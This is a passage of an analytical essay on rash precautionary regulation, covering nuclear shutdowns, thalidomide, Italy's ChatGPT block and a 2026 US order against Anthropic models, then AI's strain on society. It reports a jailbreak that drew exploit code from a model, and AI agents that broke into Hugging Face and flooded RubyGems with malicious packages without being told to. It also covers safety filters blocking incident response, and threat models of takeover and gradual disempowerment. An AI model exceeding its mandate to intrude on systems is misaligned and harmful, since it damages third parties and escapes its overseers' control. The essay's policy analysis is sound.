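On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's other reactors shut down one after another for inspection and did not restart, and by May 2012 none was running. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because of the higher electricity prices. Japan's regional utilities had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions and much less in others. The economists used these differences to see how deaths in very cold weather changed as electricity became more expensive. People who pay more for electricity heat their homes less, and cold rooms are dangerous for anyone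 with heart or lung disease. In the 21 cities the economists studied, Japan's largest, they attributed at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they compared these deaths with the toll of the accident itself. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation is projected to eventually cause another 130, for a total of 1,362. The 21 cities hold about 28% of Japan's population, so if the rest of the country reacted in the same way, higher prices would have killed about 4,600 people nationwide (1,280 ÷ 0.28). The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on this extrapolation, because the estimate for the cities alone, 1,280, is slightly below 1,362. Smaller towns may have reacted differently, since many Japanese households heat with kerosene.

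It is also hard to separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed in Japan after the disaster. For example, the government was urging people to save electricity, and the economists He and Tanaka have linked those campaigns to extra deaths in summer heat. A more basic objection is that the shutdown's death toll should not be compared with the accident's, because closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident. The right comparison is with the deaths Japan should have expected if it had kept running reactors that nobody had checked against the new evidence, which the study does not estimate.

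The Japanese shutdown showed few signs of panic. The government had strong evidence that its safety rules were inadequate, and it meant the shutdown to be temporary. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* reports that the halt was to last until the rules changed, and that nine units had restarted since 2015. But the government neglected to compare alternatives, such as inspecting the reactors in stages or helping poorer households with their winter bills.

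### Germany's choice of nuclear over coal

Germany responded to the 2011 Fukushima accident by closing its reactors for good. Parliament had voted in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but in late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures by several years. Days after the accident, Merkel had the seven oldest reactors switched off for three months. That summer parliament set a closing date for every reactor, with the last due to close at the end of 2022.

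In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the cost of shutting down more than half of the country's nuclear capacity. They used machine learning and hourly data on power plants to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. The estimated effect of the policy is the difference between this prediction and what the plants actually produced. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity. emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary of the research, adds that this remained true through 2019 and after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

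The estimated cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. In an earlier version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year. That version is also the source of the 1,100 extra deaths a year reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Such estimates depend heavily on how deadly researchers think each unit of pollution is and what value they place on a life.

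Nuclear accidents are rare but enormously expensive, so the phase-out could be worth its cost if it prevented enough of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a major accident in Germany would cost €200 billion. At €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would break even by preventing one such accident every 25 to 67 years. Germany had never had one in half a century of nuclear power, and Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk significantly for the benefits to exceed the costs.

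Merkel's decision looks more like panic than Japan's. She changed course because a technically advanced country had failed to foresee the disaster, which is a sensible reason to review safety everywhere. But Germany's Reactor Safety Commission carried out such a review and reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. Officials also skipped procedure. A court in Hesse ruled in 2013 that the order to shut down the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because the authorities had not given its owner a hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

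Haste does not fully explain the mistake, because Germans had been debating a phase-out for decades and had already passed one. Germany would have avoided much of the pollution that accounts for most of the estimated cost if it had closed coal plants before nuclear plants. But the danger of radiation was more vivid to people than the statistical deaths from coal smoke. Sunstein describes this as probability neglect, and three months of official deliberation did not correct it.

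### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

A scare can also save a good law from failing. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for insomnia and morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries. Companies began withdrawing the drug in late 1961.

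The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. Merrell applied to sell the drug there in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly rejected the application because the safety data were poor. A 1938 law let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, so a less stubborn reviewer might have let it through. Merrell had meanwhile given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for experimental use, and many patients did not know they were part of an experiment. At least 17 American children were born with injuries.

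Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and useless medicines. By June 1962 other senators had weakened his bill so much that he denounced it. On 15 July The Washington Post published the story of Kelsey and thalidomide, and the public reaction revived the bill. Both houses passed a stronger version without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

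The law required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and the FDA had to approve it before it went on sale. Researchers generally had to obtain patients' consent to experimental drugs. The approval and consent rules fitted the scandal closely, since they dealt with automatic approval and with Merrell's tablets. The requirement to prove effectiveness did not, because thalidomide worked as a sedative. That requirement came from Kefauver's earlier hearings, so Congress had evidence for it and had already gone through most of the normal procedure. The law clearly shows only one of the four marks, the lack of a planned review.

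The economist Sam Peltzman made the most influential case against the 1962 US drug amendments in 1973. He found that companies had introduced roughly 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962 but about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, and he saw little sign that the law had reduced spending on useless drugs. He likened patients' net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new medicines reached British patients years before American ones, a delay that became known as the drug lag.

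Part of the decline had other causes. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries without such a law. The economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that over the 1960s the number of new drugs produced per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so the American law probably explains some of the decline. Peltzman's finding on useless drugs also looks weaker because the FDA later reviewed some 3,400 drug products that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962 and classed about 1,050 as ineffective.

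The law therefore did harm, including to patients who died waiting for a drug that was already on sale in London. Yet Congress never repealed the requirement to prove effectiveness, and in 1992 it reduced the delays by letting the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. Both the German phase-out and the drug law had been under discussion for years before a disaster. But most of the American law addressed problems that investigators had documented in American medicine, whereas Germany acted in response to an accident at a reactor of a different design on a coast exposed to tsunamis.

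### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT, and it relied on privacy law to do so. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It based the order on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows authorities to ban processing temporarily. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people. Ten days earlier a software fault had exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some payment details. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

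The order was probably not part of the same scare as the open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, although it came eight days later. Its legal grounds had nothing to do with AGI, and the Garante had taken similar action against the companion chatbot Replika in early February, before the letter was published.

In April the Garante listed what OpenAI would have to do to resume service, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April after a four-week absence. OpenAI now gave users more information, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal.

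The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to find out how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. Their 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, covers more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' output after the block with the change in other European countries over the same days, which removes influences common to both groups, such as public holidays. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, a loss of roughly one day's work.

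They also looked for attempts to get around the block. To estimate what would have happened without the order, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures closely matched Italy's. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose significantly, as did use of Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Programmers seem to have lost a little time finding a way around the block and then resumed work.

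Even that small loss is uncertain. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used a larger sample of more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These results are hard to reconcile with a 50% fall for everyone, so the earlier figure should not be used to measure the loss from the block.

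Italy's order was fairly clearly hasty, and haste is one mark of panic. The Garante's president issued it alone under an emergency procedure, before OpenAI had a chance to respond, and the other members confirmed it afterwards. No other national authority in the EU thought a block was necessary, and in April the European regulators set up a joint task force instead. But the legal framework limited the damage. The Garante relied on a law that parliaments had debated for years, published its reasons and said what would end the block, which was temporary from the start.

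### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American order of June 2026 had no such framework. Anthropic had limited its earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. On 9 June 2026 it released a successor in two versions, Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems, and Fable 5 for the public. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

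At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models online.

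The letter was an "is informed" notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can send one to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the bureau had already used this power to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

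The power did not fit a chatbot well. Under export law, controlled technology "released" to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A Fable 5 user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it a stretch to call this a release. The bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The letter also cited a rule about military and intelligence users in a short list of countries that includes Russia and China, although the ban applied to Britons and Canadians too.

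The government could reply that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests that answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves count as controlled technology, and he finds the legal basis at least plausible. But he points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

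### The reported jailbreak

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had gotten Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a "frenzied process" inside the administration after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on.

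The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyberweapon usable, and that officials imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

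If those tests are right, the order did almost nothing to keep the demonstrated ability from attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it described the tests and named the models, while the government has not published its own assessment. According to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, more than 100 experts also argued in an open letter that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding weaknesses and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

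### The reversal

On 26 June the government let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after almost three weeks without it.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

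Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail:

- Early access: officials can test important new models and their safeguards before release.
- Information: the company will tell the government about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- Research: it will provide staff and computing power for joint work on security.
- Standards: it will help develop a voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

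Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This will remain a small inconvenience for programmers, even though Anthropic itself says that weaker models also do what the classifier is meant to prevent.

A more useful result may be a system for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. The technique that led to the shutdown would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are correct. If officials and the company had agreed on such a scale in May, they would at least have been using the same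 criteria when they argued in June.

Economists have measured the cost of closing reactors, but nobody has measured the total cost of this episode. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew, but they could switch to its older models or a competitor's. The damage to trust could last longer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that some allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and quotes the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau's warning that a country dependent on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight". In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recalls that strict controls on encryption, satellites and other products encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop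 alternatives. He thinks weak controls are dangerous too, because adversaries will obtain the technology.

### Alarm, hostility or leverage

The order has most of the marks of panic. The letter did not explain the security concern, and Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The ban suited the concern poorly because it left American hackers free to use the models but excluded foreign defenders, along with Anthropic employees who might have helped fix the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that the rules did not require such a review, and that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The ban ended through negotiations rather than a scheduled review.

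But a rule can have these marks without fear being the cause. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months before the export order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, because it would not let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Fortune (2026) reports that in early June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change that designation. When the export order came, Hegseth celebrated it as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

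The choice of target also points to hostility. Officials worried only about the ability that Amazon's researchers demonstrated should have been equally worried about GPT-5.5, which could do the same things in Anthropic's tests. Yet the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that this led some observers to suspect the administration was singling Anthropic out.

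Hostility toward Anthropic does not fully explain the administration's actions either. If officials had simply wanted to hurt the company, they would have had little reason to restore access to its best models within three weeks. They also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied. Officials were evidently nervous about advanced models in general, although they gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

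A simpler explanation is that Anthropic refused a request, so the government forced it to comply. Sacks said as much, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The order would then be a bargaining tool, which fits its ending in promises of early access and cooperation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but only anonymous sources support it.

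Alarm probably explains why the government acted within three days of the release, and the old dispute probably made it less willing to give Anthropic time or the benefit of the doubt. But the officials feared that people would use AI to attack computers, not AGI or extinction. The public played no part in the decision, because almost nobody outside the government and the two companies knew about the jailbreak until the models disappeared. The order is therefore good evidence that frightened officials can act rashly over AI, but weak evidence that warnings about human extinction lead to such decisions.

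Some critics blame Anthropic for frightening the officials. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said the order resulted from Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay asking for government power to block dangerous models. But he had also asked for outside assessments and protection against arbitrary or political decisions, and the order included neither.

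### One-off orders in place of a law

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who usually oppose AI regulation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, both free-market think tanks, had earlier attacked a White House adviser's proposal for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models. Chilson and Thierer (2026), *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, argues that the June order was worse. They compare it to the FDA suddenly telling everyone, without explanation, to stop drinking milk. They write that all software has flaws that need fixing, and that companies will delay new models if any flaw might lead to a secret order. They accuse Anthropic of doing more than any other firm to "whip up a panic", and suspect that the company will use the episode to argue for licensing. They still think Congress should pass a law on frontier models,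 with clear standards, open procedures and civilian control.

A drug company knows in advance what it has to prove to the FDA, and it can appeal, though critics of the 1962 law complain that approval takes too long. By contrast, in June 2026 the government had no published standard for deciding that an AI model was too dangerous to stay on sale. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary arrangement, under which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release.

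This left officials with few choices when they believed they had found a dangerous model. They could ask the company to withdraw it or use a power Congress had designed for something else. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private orders to single companies. Much of the order's strange form also came from its use of export law. Export controls apply to foreigners, so the government barred foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic then had to cut off Americans too because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

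Governments that wait to pass laws on advanced AI, as some opponents of alarm advise, can still regulate rashly. Officials who had no suitable power improvised one for the June order, and they may do so again. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. When a Republican member asked whether the bureau should put more effort into writing rules, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

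## Could AI destabilise society before AGI arrives?

The order against Fable 5 inconvenienced many people for three weeks. Some critics and researchers expect AI to do much more serious damage to society before anyone builds AGI. They often don't distinguish the damage AI itself can do, such as replacing workers or breaking into computer systems, from the damage caused by fear of AI, which can lead investors to sell shares or someone to attack a company. The distinction matters for policy because calmer warnings might prevent some of the harm caused by fear but wouldn't help workers replaced by software.

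Claims about instability also differ in how much damage they predict. Strain means that people or institutions suffer harm while society's basic functions continue. Unrest is disorder that police and courts struggle to contain, such as prolonged rioting. Social collapse is the failure of those basic functions. The evidence from 2026 shows a good deal of strain and a few violent crimes, but no unrest or collapse that anyone can trace to AI.

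### Jobs

The American job market was weak in November 2026, but there was no sign of mass unemployment. The country lost 6,000 jobs that month and the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). Unemployment fell because people stopped working or looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). One economist called the figures "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wanted a job had one. But if many of those million people had given up hope of finding work, the low rate would understate the damage.

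Young people starting out in office work have been hit hardest. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) summarises a study of payroll records by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs linked to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment in June 2026 was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and there was no similar gap among experienced workers.

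The economists saw little sign of extra departures, so this gap seems to have opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Kaymak (2026) supports this in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, he found, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. They were leaving or losing their old ones no faster than before.

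The largest estimate of the damage is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. That is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million such jobs the earlier trend would have produced. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports this estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

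*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a different method, comparing recent graduates in the national household survey with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group in the summer of 2026, even when the measure included people who wanted a job but had stopped searching.

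These results can be reconciled. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey, but is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. The payroll gap may also be exaggerated. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say that it shrinks when they account for education, that it is larger than the gap in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. They describe their findings as patterns and do not claim that AI caused them.

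Fear of AI might explain some of the weak hiring. A manager who expects software to take over junior work next year has a reason to leave a post empty now, even if the software never does the job. The payroll study is some evidence against this explanation, because the declines are concentrated in occupations where people already use AI to automate tasks. But managers in those occupations are also the most likely to expect more automation, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of automation from the effect of expecting it.

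All this puts strain on a fairly small group. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour-market analyst Berger (2026) proposes a useful threshold for something worse, persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer than it did then. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause it, though he expects lower pay and costly career changes for many people, spread over years and probably decades.

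### Borrowed money

Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and the lenders will lose money if AI does not earn enough. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

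The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on that maker's chips. If the AI company then failed, the chip maker would lose both its investment and a customer, and its lenders would be less likely to be repaid. Opacity makes this worse because lenders who can't tell which firms are in trouble may stop lending to all of them.

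The Bank thinks stress in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others. Several of the pressures it describes have little to do with AI, including a war in the Middle East, high energy prices and growing government debt. Despite these pressures, it found that problems had spread little between markets since July and that the British financial system had been resilient, so its warning is about how much damage the next shock could do.

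AI could cause a debt crisis and a jobs crisis at the same time, even though lenders lose if it disappoints and workers lose if it succeeds. Competition might push the price of AI so low that it replaced many workers while its makers earned too little to repay their loans. Even then, the likely result would be a severe recession. The financial system came much closer to failure in 2008 than it has in 2026, and most people could still use their bank cards because governments rescued the banks.

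### Agents that attacked other companies

In May 2026, AI agents flooded RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, with malicious packages. The service had to suspend new sign-ups for several days. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI's and used the packages to collect information that was already public. OpenAI confirmed their involvement and described their tasks as benign.

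The attack on Hugging Face two months later was more serious. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them, which OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no evidence of tampering with its public models.

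Neither attack disrupted anything that society depends on. The cause is more worrying than the damage, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack these companies. Agents that behaved this way inside a payment network or an electricity company could do far more harm. The Bank of England now says that recent incidents have shown how hard agents are to control, alone or in groups, and that they make cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability. Many banks also rely on the same few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could affect all of them at once.

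The Record reports that when Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the work. Safeguards against AI misuse can therefore slow down the people repairing the damage.

### The Citrini memo

The best-known case of damage from fear of AI began with a fictional memo. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which is written as if looking back from June 2028. In this scenario, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed. American unemployment has reached 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% and the economy is caught in a spiral of falling prices (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days.

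On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) describes the market as being in "free fall" and reports that IBM's shares dropped 13%, and those of the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler more than 9% each. But the Dow stood at nearly 50,000, so the fall was less than 2%, compared with almost 23% on a single day in October 1987.

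Reporters disagreed about how much of the fall to blame on the memo. DePorre (2026) called it the primary reason, while noting that its authors had said it was not a prediction and that investors were already nervous. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the memo may have "partly caused" the dip. The newsletter The Bull Investor (2026) also blamed new American tariff threats.

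IBM's shares may have fallen for another reason. On the same Monday, Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help companies modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language used on many IBM mainframes. Investors who sold IBM that day may have been reacting to a real product that threatened its business. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) offers some support for this. It is an event study, which adds up, over several days, the differences between a share's actual return and the return investors would normally have expected. Over the three days around 24 February, the sharpest falls by this measure were among the companies that stood to lose most from faster modernisation of old software. A general panic about AI would probably have affected companies more evenly. The study is exploratory and covers only about 30 companies.

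A fall in share prices can be a correction rather than damage. If the memo alerted investors to a threat they had overlooked, the lower prices were more accurate than the earlier ones. Fear would be a more likely explanation if the share prices of companies named in the memo had fallen further than those of similar companies it left out, and had then recovered without any change in the companies' business.

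The economy has not followed the scenario so far. Rainey reports that, nine months after the memo appeared, unemployment was 4% and prices were rising by 3.7% a year, not falling, as they would in a deflationary spiral. June 2028 is a year and a half away, so these figures can't rule out a later crisis.

Share prices swung again in the second half of 2026, while researchers were publicly warning about human extinction. The Bank of England attributes the volatility partly to uncertainty about how quickly companies will build data centres and how much they will earn from them. Those are ordinary worries about profit, and an investor who expected everyone to die within ten years would have little reason to move from shares into bonds.

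### Violence and threats

In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document about the danger of AI to humanity. A few days earlier, somebody fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

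The two attacks are well documented, but their motives are less certain and probably differ. If the prosecutors are right, the attack on Altman's home shows that fear of extinction can contribute to violence. The note in Indianapolis mentioned only data centres, which people oppose for many reasons.

Such violence is rare even though, if the poll for The Argument is right, tens of millions of Americans think AI is likely to cause human extinction. Both attacks came months before the warnings of September 2026, so those warnings cannot have inspired them.

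A few attacks can affect people other than their victims, even if they do not amount to unrest. A councillor may vote differently after somebody shoots at a colleague's home. AI companies may tell the public less about what they are building and where their staff work. Violence could also discredit people who give accurate warnings, because opponents can portray them as the attackers' allies.

### Opposition to data centres

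Local opposition has slowed AI far more than violence has. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that residents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. These totals include projects that later went ahead, and some of the projects would have run into trouble over power or money anyway.

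Opposition to data centres seems to have little to do with fear of superintelligence. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of open land, and candidates in the November 2026 elections took up the issue of bills. These complaints would remain even if every researcher stopped talking about extinction. Where they are accurate, they describe damage done by AI itself, because AI needs data centres.

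Most opponents have also used lawful means, such as planning hearings, lawsuits and ballot measures. A town that votes against a data centre may be making an expensive mistake, but its institutions are working as they should. Stability would be at greater risk if residents repeatedly won such votes and companies built the data centres anyway.

### How strain could lead to catastrophe

Nothing AI did to society in 2026 threatened human survival, but some researchers think present harms could make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor. This is a situation or event that may not threaten humanity by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the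 usual example.

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate how a risk factor works. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 20%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5% if there is such a war and 1% if there isn't. The total risk is then 1.8% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%). If rivalry over AI raises the chance of war to 25%, the total rises to 2.0%. AI has added 0.2 percentage points, although no AI system in the example could destroy humanity.

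Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a chain of this kind, which begins with competition between the United States and China:

1. Governments come to see AI as a race against rival powers.
2. They cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and invest in AI weapons.
3. An "AI cold war" makes armed conflict between them more likely.
4. The countries at war use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or develop worse ones.
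5. The destruction kills everyone or leaves the survivors permanently unable to recover.

Good evidence supports the start of the chain. An American government commission on AI warned that the country's technological lead was under threat, and in September 2026 President Trump said his worry was failing to win at AI. The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which fits the second step, though governments have continued to discuss AI safety with one another.

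The third link, from rivalry to war, is the weakest. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons for four decades without fighting each other directly, though they came close in the Cuban missile crisis, and they signed arms-control treaties during the race. If two AI rivals did go to war, they would probably be fighting over territory or alliances, and it would be hard to say how much AI had contributed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say only that such a cold war is conceivable. Nobody knows whether humanity could recover from a nuclear war, but that uncertainty applies to every path to nuclear war, not just those involving AI.

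Fear can push policy in more than one direction. In this chain, fear of falling behind leads governments to hurry and neglect safety. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that belief in a race can be harmful even if the rival's success would not be harmful.

### Damage that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms might together lead to catastrophe. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption, and each makes the others harder to deal with. People who no longer trust the news, for instance, may ignore an official warning about a cyberattack. In such a catastrophe, society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes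 an irreversible collapse.

This theory explains why someone might worry about both bias and extinction. It is hard to test, however, because damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people can repair it. An organisation that needs ten days to recover from each cyberattack can cope with two attacks a month but not four. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends on how quickly damage and repair happen across a whole society, which nobody has measured, and on a point of no return that nobody can locate in advance.

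*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a possible catastrophe in which people permanently lose their influence while society stays rich and orderly. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, a government could ignore its citizens without losing much revenue or military strength. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, so each decision to hand more control to AI would look sensible to whoever made it.

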